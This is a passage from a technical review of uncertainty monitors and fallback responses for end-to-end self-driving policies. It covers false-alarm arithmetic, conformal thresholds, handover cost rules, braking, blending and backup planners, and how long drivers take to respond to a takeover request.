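An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows. The table shows the number of false alarms at different false positive rates if each window counts separately. The precision columns are based on the assumption that the monitor catches 73% of failures.

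| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Precision with one failure per hour | Precision with one failure per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1,008 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 5% (95% threshold) | 180 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 1% (99% threshold) | 36 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% (99.9% threshold) | 3.6 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.001% (99.999% threshold) | 0.036, or one in 28 hours | 95% | 17% |

At the rates Michelmore and colleagues found, a car that failed once an hour would give about 1,400 alarms for each failure it caught. A 99.9% threshold would reduce this to about six. But a policy that fails every hour is a poor one, and with one failure per 100 hours, even the 99.999% threshold would give about five false alarms for every correct one.

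The lower rows also look better than they are, because a stricter threshold catches fewer failures. A 99.9% threshold set in sunshine may not still give 3.6 false alarms an hour in rain.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction replaces the fitted curve with a ranking. Suppose a car has completed 99 uneventful trips, and engineers record the highest uncertainty score from each. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th of these scores, counting from the lowest. If the next uneventful trip comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It lands above the threshold in five of them, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the trip is 5%. In general, for $n$ calibration trips and an accepted rate $\delta$, the threshold is the score ranked

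$$k = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$$

The guarantee holds for any shape of distribution, as long as the calibration trips and the new trip are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. With $n$ calibration trips, a rank-based threshold cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 trips requires at least 999 calibration trips.

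Ranking whole trips instead of individual frames avoids the problem that neighbouring frames resemble each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on complete robot runs for this reason, so its bound covers a false alarm at any moment of a successful run. In driving, a 5% false-alarm rate per one-hour trip means a false alarm on one trip in twenty, while 5% per second means 180 an hour. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold but allows a false alarm in about one successful run in ten.

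Exchangeability fails when the car is calibrated in summer and driven in winter. Winter trips may all have higher scores, and the 5% bound then no longer applies. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, acknowledges the same problem with tasks that were unavailable for calibration. In its experiments, scores from successful runs looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which is encouraging but does not restore the guarantee.

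### Conformal monitors in practice

The same ranking can limit missed failures instead of false alarms if the calibration data consist of failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built a driver warning system this way. A prediction program forecasts how other road users will move, and the system warns the driver when the forecast distance to one of them is too short. To set the limit, Luo and colleagues take past situations that did become unsafe and choose a distance that covers all but a share $\epsilon$ of the forecasts. With $M$ unsafe examples, the chance of missing a new unsafe situation is at most

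$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. They tested the system on the nuScenes and Lyft driving recordings, using roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Average miss rates stayed within the bound, and the false positive rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

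These are good results, but Luo and colleagues pooled the recordings and split them at random, which made exchangeability almost certain. Their system predicted closeness to other road users rather than failures of an end-to-end policy. Even a 1% false positive rate would give 36 false alarms an hour if the car checked once a second.

The bound also holds only on average over many calibrations. For a 4% target on the Lyft data, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0019 across 100 random splits, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and larger than the target, although Luo and colleagues call such variances very low. Some of this variation is noise from small test sets. Still, a company that calibrates once on 50 examples could end up with a miss rate well above 4%. Misses can also cluster, and Luo and colleagues accept that this makes the guarantee less reassuring for the operator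 of a large fleet than for one driver.

A further experiment, on a robot gripper, shows that a guaranteed miss rate is little evidence of a monitor's quality. With a useful score and a 5% target for the miss rate, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but only because the system sounded the alarm on almost every grasp, including 90% to 95% of the successful ones.

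The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the policy fails. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), in which alerts can request a human takeover, calculates this rate by dividing the acceptable share of runs that fail without an alert by the share of all runs that fail. If one drive in 50 would fail and the operator accepts one failure without an alert per 1,000 drives, the monitor may miss 5% of failures.

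A bound on misses can also require a minimum lead time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) counts a failure as missed unless the alert comes at least 0.25 seconds beforehand. Its monitors, each calibrated on 50 unsafe simulated flights, kept the miss rate below the chosen limit on 500 test flights. A driving monitor could require ten seconds instead, but if its score predicts failures poorly that far ahead, keeping misses within the limit would mean many more false alarms.

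Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, limit false alarms instead. Their monitor, FIPER, combines a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images are with the entropy of the robot's possible next movements, and raises an alarm only when both are high. They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. They calibrated it for false alarm rates between 1% and 10% and averaged the results:

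| Threshold | Failures missed | Successful runs with a false alarm | Conformal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 41% | 13% | Yes |
| Band that varies during the run | 28% | 16% | Yes |
| Separate percentile for each moment | 9% | 35% | No |

Even the versions with a guarantee had false-alarm rates above 10%, the upper end of the target range. The guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, and the tests included changed objects and starting positions. Römer and colleagues also calibrated on the same runs that trained part of the monitor, which the proof does not strictly allow. On the real tasks, they had only ten calibration runs, too few for a rank-based method to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%. The version without a guarantee had the best overall score, but it gave a false alarm in more than a third of successful runs.

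### When a handover is worth its cost

None of these methods says which false alarm rate to aim for. That depends on what a handover costs and how much it helps. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy will crash if it keeps control, $C_c$ the cost of a crash, $C_h$ the cost of a handover and $a$ the share of crashes that a handover averts. Keeping control has an expected cost of $pC_c$. Handing over costs $C_h$ plus the crashes that still happen, so it is the better choice when

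$$C_h + p(1-a)C_c < pC_c$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{C_h}{a\,C_c}$$

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a handover and a handover prevents half of crashes, the car should hand over when $p$ exceeds 0.02%. The threshold is higher for a late alarm because the handover is less likely to prevent the crash. If it prevents only 5% of crashes, the threshold rises to 0.2%.

If each failure is a crash, the policy that fails once an hour has an average risk of 1 in 3,600 per second, or 0.028%. This is already above 0.02%, so under the rule a person should drive the whole time. For a policy that fails once in 100 hours, the risk after an alarm with a 28% false positive rate is only 0.0007%, which is too low to justify a handover. After an alarm at the 99.9% threshold, the risk is 0.2%, which is high enough to justify one.

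The expected harm from a handover is unlikely to stay constant, though. It includes the risk that the driver makes a mistake while taking over, and it rises if repeated false alarms make the driver slower to respond.

The rule also needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 0.2% of the moments given a value of 0.2% should end in a crash. A raw variance does not meet this requirement. For example, a steering variance of 0.5 square degrees equals 0.00015 square radians, so with a threshold of 0.0002 it triggers a handover when expressed in square degrees but not in square radians. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on the ranking of moments, which is the same in either unit.

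To turn variance into a probability, engineers have to count outcomes. Suppose that 1 of 10,000 recorded moments with a variance near 4 square degrees led to a crash, and 20 of 10,000 with a variance near 40. The probabilities are 0.01% and 0.2%, so only the higher variance justifies a handover at the 0.02% threshold. Changing the dropout rate would require a new count, because it changes the variance without changing the risk. Fog might also require a new count. The counts have to be large, too, because at a risk of 0.02%, engineers would need about 50,000 moments to observe ten crashes.

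A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily calibrated either. RiskMonitor averages four models, each trained on all the collisions but only a quarter of the safe examples. This multiplies the odds of a collision by four, so a true risk of 1% would come out at about 4%. As a later improvement, Xiong and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. That would not fully correct this error, because leaving out safe examples adds a constant to the raw score. RiskMonitor's probability also refers to coming within a metre of another road user, so the rule would have to use the cost of a near miss.

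### From frames to alarms

If the score stays high for six seconds while the car passes a parked lorry, the monitor produces six false windows, but the person in the car hears only one false alarm. The 1,008 false windows per hour at a 28% rate could therefore be hundreds of short alarms or 100 alarms of about ten seconds each.

Xiong and colleagues grouped frames into events for RiskMonitor, which avoids counting the same event more than once. Their thousands of frames contained only 67 to 115 collision episodes per planner, so the evidence is limited.

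However, counting events can understate false alarms at low thresholds. As the threshold falls, separate alarms merge, and a monitor that never switches off produces just one long alarm. To correct for this, Xiong and colleagues assign each threshold the highest false alarm rate reached at that threshold or any stricter one. Reporting the share of time the alarm is on would also reveal such a monitor.

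Many false alarms are brief, so a simple remedy is to sound the alarm only after the score has stayed high for some time. This works better when the safe windows that score above the threshold are isolated than when they come in runs. The table below compares two cases, assuming in both that 28% of safe windows are above the threshold. In one case, each second's score is independent of the last, and in the other, the score stays high for five seconds at a time on average.

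| Seconds the score must stay high | False alarms per hour, independent seconds | False alarms per hour, five-second runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 726 | 202 | none |
| 3 | 57 | 129 | 2 s |
| 5 | 4 | 83 | 4 s |

In this example, the persistence filter nearly eliminates random flickers but leaves about two fifths of the longer alarms, even with a four-second delay. Fog and unfamiliar scenery last much longer than five seconds, so the filter would remove few of the false alarms they cause. The delay also shortens the lead time by the same amount. In the first crash that Michelmore and colleagues list, uncertainty crossed the threshold 3.5 seconds beforehand, so a three-second requirement would have left at most 0.5 seconds.

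Stocco, Weiss and colleagues use a gentler filter, averaging recent scores so that one odd frame doesn't set off SelfOracle. Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over a short sliding window greatly reduced false alarms compared with using only the latest score, and delayed detection only slightly. Summing all scores since the start of the run delayed detection much more, and worked mainly because failed runs lasted longer, which wouldn't help on the road.

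Grewal and colleagues take the highest score in each second, which is the opposite of filtering because a single frame can set off the alarm. They chose the maximum because averaging within the window had given less promising results in earlier work. Those results came from a scoring system that weights recall far above precision, so it would favour a sensitive alarm over one that goes off less often.

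## What the car does when uncertainty rises

An alarm helps only if the car or a person responds to it. When uncertainty passes the threshold, the car can warn the driver, slow down, blend the driver's steering with its own, switch to another controller, plan a more cautious path, or stop.

| Response | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A person ready to act | Nothing changes until the person does |
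| Slow down | Following traffic that can slow too | The car still follows the uncertain plan |
| Blend steering | A person who is already steering | The average of two safe commands can be unsafe |
| Switch controller | A second controller that can handle the scene | Both may miss the same object |
| Plan cautiously | At least one safe path among the candidates | Fails if every network makes the same mistake |
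| Stop | Enough distance and a safe place to stop | The car may block the road |

Slowing down is the oldest of these responses. Pomerleau's test vehicle set its speed according to how well its network could reconstruct the camera image. Slowing down also makes the other responses easier by leaving more time for them. A car 40 metres from a stationary obstacle would reach it in three seconds at 30 mph and in six at 15 mph.

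The lead time needed for an automatic stop is simple to work out. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ metres before it stops. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in

$$t = \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds, so this is the shortest warning that can prevent a collision with a stationary object, ignoring delays in the computer and brakes. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds at 30 mph and 3.9 at 70 mph. Hard braking at 8 m/s² needs 0.8 and 2.0 seconds. Liang and colleagues' consistency monitor, which averaged 1.3 to 1.6 seconds of warning for the failures it caught, would therefore often allow a hard stop in a city but not on a motorway. A handover needs more time than this.

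### Three warning levels in CARLA

In their 2019 study, Michelmore and colleagues connected uncertainty to several of these responses at once. They used the CARLA simulator and a version of PilotNet that chose among bins of steering angles. The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a single road. The training data came from safe human driving in this scenario, always in the "clear noon" weather setting.

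The main signal was decision confidence, the share of sampled networks that roughly agreed with the car's command. Mutual information was a second check for cases where most networks agreed but the rest strongly favoured a different command.

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | None |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
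| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take control |

Suppose the computer samples 100 networks, each of which assigns probability 1 to either steering left or steering right. If 55 choose left, confidence is 0.55 and the car brakes. If 65 do, the car slows down and alerts the operator. If 75 do, confidence alone would not trigger a warning, but the car still slows down because mutual information is 0.56 nats. The warnings stop only when about 84 networks agree.

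In unfamiliar conditions, the car's estimated probability of staying safe was 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them. In its training conditions, the car scored 1.00 and never stopped to ask for a takeover. The lack of stops matters because a car that braked at every opportunity would also have avoided the obstacle.

The experiment shows that acting on a network's own uncertainty can prevent crashes, which a detection score like AUROC cannot show. But the car slowed down and braked by itself, and no human driver took part, so the result is not evidence that the operator could have taken control in time. The same is true of Xiong and colleagues' braking tests with RiskMonitor.

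The scenario also favours braking, since stopping works best against a hazard like a stationary vehicle straight ahead. A car braking at only 4 m/s² can stop from about 40 mph within 40 metres. Michelmore and colleagues set their thresholds after observing how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle, so the 0.90 figure applies to a hazard for which they had tuned the alarm. The before-and-after comparison used the network trained with variational inference, which leaves open whether dropout would have worked as well.

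They tuned the alarm on drives recorded while the network itself was steering, and so avoided a problem that affects the Udacity comparisons. A different controller would take the car into positions that the tested network might never reach.

### What the 95% guarantee covers

The sample-size formula for decision confidence also applies to these safety estimates, where each sample is a complete simulated drive. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 drives. The required number grows with the inverse square of the error, so an error of 0.001 would take about 1.84 million drives.

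An error of 0.05 is large for a safety claim, because a score of 1.00 with that margin is compatible with a crash on one drive in twenty. The formula overstates the error near 0 and 1, though. If none of the 738 drives ended in a crash, an exact calculation puts the crash rate below about 0.4% at the same confidence level. A rate of 0.4% would still be far too high for a car that meets obstacles every day.

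Sampling error also affects the warnings. With 128 sampled networks, the error bound is about 0.12, which is wider than the gap between the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.7. A true confidence of 0.71 could therefore be estimated at below 0.6, and the car would brake when it should have done nothing.

More simulated drives reduce only the sampling error in the safety estimate. They do not correct for differences between the simulator and real driving, such as simulated tyres that grip better than real ones or an obstacle that is always the same model of car. Decision confidence similarly misses errors that most of the sampled networks share. If 95% of them steer towards a white trailer because they fail to distinguish it from the sky, decision confidence is 0.95 and the car carries on.

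### Dropout in the rain

In a second experiment, Michelmore and colleagues measured how safely the networks drove without the warning system. The car started about ten metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit while staying within marked boundaries. They trained the networks on drives by CARLA's autopilot, then tested the three Bayesian methods in weather that the training data did not include.

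| Method | Estimated safety |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 |
| Dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Dropout, with rain included | 0.58 |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but it failed badly in the rain. Including the rainy drives lowered its average from 0.87 to 0.58, so they must have made up at least about a third of all drives. If they made up exactly a third, the car failed in practically every rainy drive. Michelmore and colleagues expect training in all weathers to fix this, and suggest using such tests to decide which data to collect next.

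Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes the fewest assumptions about the posterior, did worse than variational inference. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its wide variance, which they say can help avoid collisions but caused more drives to leave the boundaries in these tests. A network with more faithful uncertainty estimates can therefore still drive worse.

The roundabout test does not show whether the uncertainty estimated with dropout rose in the rain. If it did, the warning system could have stopped many of the failing drives; otherwise, the car would have left its lane without warning. Running the three-level system on the same rainy drives would have shown whether it did.

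### Sharing the steering

Blending avoids a sudden change of control by giving the human more influence as uncertainty grows. The formula in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* is

$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_N + \sigma\,u_H, \qquad \sigma = \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Here $u_N$ is the network's command, $u_H$ is the human's, and the constant $\kappa$ converts variance into the human's share. Suppose the network steers straight ahead, the human steers 10 degrees left, and $\kappa$ is 0.02 per square degree.

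| Variance (square degrees) | Human's share $\sigma$ | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1° left |
| 25 | 0.5 | 5° left |
| 50 | 1.0 | 10° left |
| 60 | 1.2 | 12° left |

In the last row, the car turns further than the human asked, because the formula does not limit $\sigma$ to 1. If the network had been steering 5 degrees right, its share of −0.2 would have reversed that command, and the car would have steered 13 degrees left. Capping $\sigma$ at 1 would fix this. $\kappa$ also has to change with the dropout rate.

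A harder problem is what to use for $u_H$ when the human isn't steering. If the computer treats the lack of input as a command to go straight, then on a bend where the network correctly commands 8 degrees and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the car would steer only 4 degrees and run wide. Amini and colleagues found that the variance was highest on tight bends, so this would happen where it does the most harm. If the computer instead sets $\sigma$ to zero whenever nobody is steering, the network keeps full control however high its uncertainty. Blending therefore works only when the human is already steering, which makes it closer to driver assistance than to a takeover.

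The blended controller can also fail when the human and the network each choose a safe path. If they choose opposite sides of an obstacle, an equal blend can steer the car toward the obstacle, just as averaging the two steering angles would. Amini and colleagues proposed the blended controller but did not report any driving with it.

### Switching to an expert controller

In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) trained a neural network to steer from camera images by imitating a model predictive controller. The controller repeatedly simulates possible sequences of actions over a short horizon, applies the first action of the best one and plans again. When the network's combined epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty passed a threshold, the controller took over completely.

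The training program found the threshold by trial and error. It drew candidates from a bell curve, tried each in simulation, fitted a new bell curve to the most successful ones and repeated the process. A candidate earned one point for each time step under the network's control and a bonus equal to the maximum number of time steps for completing the task. Without the points for using the network, the best threshold would have been zero, because the expert generally drove better.

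This reward favours the highest threshold that still leaves the expert enough time to recover, so the right threshold depends on who takes over. Lee and colleagues' expert updated its commands 40 to 60 times a second and could begin correcting the car almost immediately. A human reacts more slowly, so the same procedure would yield a lower threshold and more false alarms.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-fifth-scale car driving round a track at 5 metres per second, about 11 mph. When an unfamiliar obstacle appeared, uncertainty rose and the expert took over in time to avoid it. But they acknowledge that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal".

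Another of their experiments suggests why. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, uncertainty grew with the size of an unfamiliar object in the image. An obstacle in the road looks twice as wide at half the distance, so if the driving network behaves the same way, its uncertainty will be highest when little time remains to react.

The simulator also gave the expert the exact state of the car, which a real backup would not have. A real car with a controller that could handle every unfamiliar obstacle would have less need for the network. Lee and colleagues answer that an expert may be impractical to use all the time, either because it needs too much computing power or because it is a person who gets tired.

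### Choosing a path that every network accepts

Uncertainty can also change the plan without any change of driver. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, call their version robust imitative planning. It uses an ensemble of networks, each of which can score any path $y$ by how likely a human expert would be to drive it in the scene $x$. The cautious planner judges each path by its lowest score and picks the path for which that score is highest:

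$$y^* = \arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\ln q_k(y \mid x)$$

Another term, omitted here, favours paths that end near the destination. An invented example with three networks shows how the choice works. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the obstacle at speed | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Slow down behind it | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

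The cautious planner slows down because one network scores passing the obstacle as very unlike expert driving, whereas a planner that averages the scores would pass. The cautious planner needs no threshold and raises no alarms, so it avoids false alarms, but it may drive too timidly.

Filos and colleagues trained their planners on one CARLA town and tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of scenes with features missing from that town. They counted a drive as successful if the car reached its destination without any infraction.

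| Planner | Unusual turns (70 drives) | Hills (40 drives) | Roundabouts (50 drives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The second row is a control. Its planner also uses an ensemble, but it judges each path by the highest score any network gives it, and it succeeded on only 6% of roundabout drives. The improvement must therefore come from how the planner handles disagreement, because having several networks did not help by itself. On the unusual turns, the gap between 74% and 87% is about as large as the reported errors and could be due to chance. The gap on roundabouts is much clearer, but the cautious planner still failed on more than half of those drives.

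For such cases, Filos and colleagues added a version that queries an expert when the variance of the networks' scores for the chosen path exceeds a threshold. The car then follows the expert's path and uses it to update the networks. In the table above, slowing down would not trigger a query, but passing might. Variance measures only disagreement, however. If all three networks scored the best available path at −20, the variance would be zero and the car would not query the expert, even though every network rated the path as extremely unlike expert driving.

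To check the signal, the CARNOVEL researchers recorded uncertainty four seconds before the crash in 50 crash scenes for each method. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not. Stopping from 70 mph within four seconds would require hard braking. Every CARNOVEL task is designed to be unfamiliar, so the variance may partly reflect the type of road rather than the approaching crash.

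With expert help, the success rate on the hardest tasks rose as the number of demonstrations grew. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which had also produced the training drives. It took over immediately when the planner queried it. Filos and colleagues suggest that the car could ask a human driver to take back control instead, but they did not test this.

The more recent *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates aleatoric uncertainty at each point of an overhead map made from camera images, and its planner uses the map to choose a path more cautiously. This approach suits uncertainty caused by a poor view of the scene, which a handover would often not resolve.

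### Braking when planned speeds disagree

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests braking in response to uncertainty with a more modern planner, EnDfuser. Each candidate path implies a speed, and if the variance of those speeds exceeds a threshold, a safety rule overrides the plan and brakes the car towards a standstill.

| CARLA benchmark | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts |
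|---|---|---|---|
| LAV, no rule | 76.4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV, with rule | 78.1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Longest6, no rule | 62.6 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6, with rule | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

Collisions with vehicles fell on both benchmarks, but timeouts rose, and in the heavier traffic of Longest6 the lost progress cancelled out the safety gain. The 1.7-point improvement on LAV over 27 runs could easily be chance, since scores varied by four or five points between runs.

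Any rule that makes a car brake more will probably reduce collisions, so Wintel and colleagues, who built EnDfuser, also tested driving 0.5 or 1 km/h slower throughout. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the uncertainty rule did, but caused more timeouts. This suggests that braking when the policy is uncertain works better than always driving slower, though these scores are noisy too.

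Wintel and colleagues also examined the 100 moments with the highest speed variance in one Longest6 evaluation. Of these, 83 involved other road users, and the researchers could see no clear cause for the other 17. Seven of the 100 included a collision and nine more showed other unsafe driving. The remaining 84 showed no visibly unsafe behaviour, though some may have been dangerous moments that ended well.

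They report that less than 0.001% of frames were above the 0.4 threshold that would trigger the rule. That is fewer than seven of about 700,000 frames, too few to explain the change in collisions or timeouts. The figure may be a proportion misprinted as a percentage, in which case it would be fewer than 700 frames.

The car was also slow, averaging about 8 km/h on LAV and 5 km/h on Longest6. From 8 km/h, gentle braking stops a car in under a metre. We can therefore learn little from these results about braking in response to uncertainty at motorway speeds, where a false alarm would also be far more dangerous.

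### Fallbacks in recent planners

Much recent work follows the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline that takes over when safety is threatened. A verified baseline for driving is hard to produce. Guan and colleagues find that most public papers on end-to-end driving report better test results rather than provide formal guarantees.

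Recent designs also tend to switch when they predict a specific danger, and uncertainty plays little part. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a fallback to the end-to-end planners UniAD, VAD and TCP. Its monitor predicts the movements of the car and surrounding traffic over three seconds and enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for error. A rule-based controller takes over if enough recent checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal. It also takes over if the car has stalled for no valid reason, so that an over-cautious car doesn't stay stuck. Control returns to the planner only after an unbroken series of safe checks, which prevents the car from switching back and forth.

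ARGUS prevented 64.38% of traffic violations, including collisions, without a human taking over. Its takeover decisions had an $F_3$ score of 0.899. A monitor that caught every danger would get the same score even if only 47% of its takeovers were necessary. Unneeded takeovers are less of a problem for ARGUS than for a system that hands control to a human, because its rule-based controller keeps driving and no human gets frustrated by them.

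*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs a learned planner and a rule-based planner side by side. A shared check rejects any path predicted to cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both planners' paths fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². In 1,118 simulated scenarios, there were 40 at-fault collisions without the check and 16 with it. Ten of those 16 came from benchmark flaws that no planner could have avoided.

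The second planner did not reduce collisions further, since each planner alone had 15 or 17 with the same check and brake, but the car had to stop less often. At least one path failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, while both failed in only 0.12%. In about five out of six of those steps, the car could therefore follow the other planner's path instead of braking. This is a strong argument for trying a second planner before resorting to an emergency stop or a human. The check assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and it cannot account for objects missing from its input.

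A fallback may also never be used. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) pairs a vision-language driving model with a rule-based fallback controller that cuts speed by 40%. The conditions for switching to it never arose on the paper's benchmark, so the fallback went untested. The safety system's whole effect came from limits on steering and throttle during normal driving.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) instead has the planner check, before each step, that the car will still have a safe escape path afterwards, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. If the planner cannot find one, the car follows the escape path from the previous step. The car therefore always has a safe option, provided that it starts in a safe state and the planner does not underestimate where others could go. An uncertainty alarm, by contrast, may sound when no safe path is left. In *AutoAgent0*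 (2026), for example, recovery paths must pass a safety check, but if none does, the car brakes as a last resort, without the same assurance of safety.

### Treating uncertainty as a reason to abstain

*Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) found in an experiment that counting uncertainty as danger was the main source of false alarms. The system it tested uses a small language model to classify the intentions of nearby road users, with "uncertain" as one possible label. If the car's planned manoeuvre conflicts with this classification, the system blocks it and steers the plan back towards the lane centre.

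The first version counted an "uncertain" answer as half a conflict, which caused all nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving (1.54 a minute). In the second version, an uncertain answer could no longer trigger an intervention by itself, and the rate fell to 0.34 a minute, or about 20 an hour, though that estimate is based on only two false alarms. On unfamiliar highway recordings, the second version still produced 7.5 false alarms a minute.

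The change also delayed one detection until 1.1 seconds after the car had begun to drift. Xu and Sankar conclude that the earlier detection was a coincidence caused by the same scoring flaw as the false alarms. The "uncertain" label is a language model's answer about other people's intentions, so the finding may not apply to disagreement within an ensemble. The finding still shows how a frequent alarm can appear to predict crashes.

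In the main test, a replay of a real crash with a substitute planner, the system intervened about 0.16 seconds before the car would have left the road, and kept it on the road in all ten replays. In four other crash recordings, the system reacted too late, when the car was already at the edge. A fraction of a second is too short for a person to take over, even though it is sometimes enough for an automatic correction.

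Some designs therefore ask a human for help only as a last resort. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence for robots in general: stop, back up to the last safe state, search again for a plan, and only then request remote human control. It also calls for reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops is safe but useless. Once a car has stopped, a person can take as long as they need to understand the scene, unless the car is in a live traffic lane.

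## Whether a driver can respond in time

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a video or talks on the phone. A few seconds before a hazard, a sound, light or vibration signals the participant to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long people take to respond and how much time they need.

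### Touching the wheel, controlling the car and understanding the road

The international standard ISO 21959 measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some use the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others use the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint use deliberate input because getting physically ready seems to be mostly reflex and takes nearly the same time in different situations. Measuring only to first touch therefore makes handovers look faster and more uniform than they are.

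Even a deliberate input does not show that the driver understands the situation. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car, and notes that these develop at different rates. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover. They cite an attempt to predict good or bad control from the first three seconds, which used several physiological measurements but reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of only 64%.

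No single measured figure exists for how long drivers take to become fully aware of the situation. The closest substitute is the time budget that studies recommend, which runs from the takeover request to the hazard. Liang, Calvert and van Lint subtracted takeover times from these budgets and found that researchers recommend an average of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Part of that margin is for comfort. One study in the review tested margins of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its target. A total budget of seven seconds is common, but an early study found that drivers given that long still understood the situation poorly.

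### How long drivers take

In the largest meta-analysis in the review, which covers 520 sets of takeovers, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Individual times have a long right tail, so some drivers need far longer than the mean. Drivers in one experiment took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*).

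Takeovers look much faster in real test cars than in simulators. Across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average takeover took 1.14 seconds, with manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint think this suggests that simulator results may not carry over to real cars. But attention could explain much of the gap, since the people in the test cars were probably trained safety drivers watching the road, while many simulator participants were busy with something else.

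Heavy traffic can also slow a driver's response. In one simulator study, younger drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic. A phone conversation raised this to 2.76 seconds, while heavy traffic without a phone raised it to 3.52. Reading seems to be worse. In another study, younger readers averaged 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33, although they were under little time pressure. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020) also found that reaction time on real roads depended on what the driver had been doing.

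Drivers also take over faster when they have little time. In one experiment, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the hazard, and their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. Takeover times measured with long warnings therefore overestimate how long drivers would take to respond to a late alarm. However, drivers under time pressure tend to overreact and control the car less well.

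### Three seconds before a stationary obstacle

As with an automatic stop, braking at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ uses up $v/2a$ seconds of warning. If the alarm sounds $L$ seconds before the car would hit a stationary object, the driver must therefore react within

$$r = L - \frac{v}{2a}$$

With firm braking at 6 m/s², the limits are:

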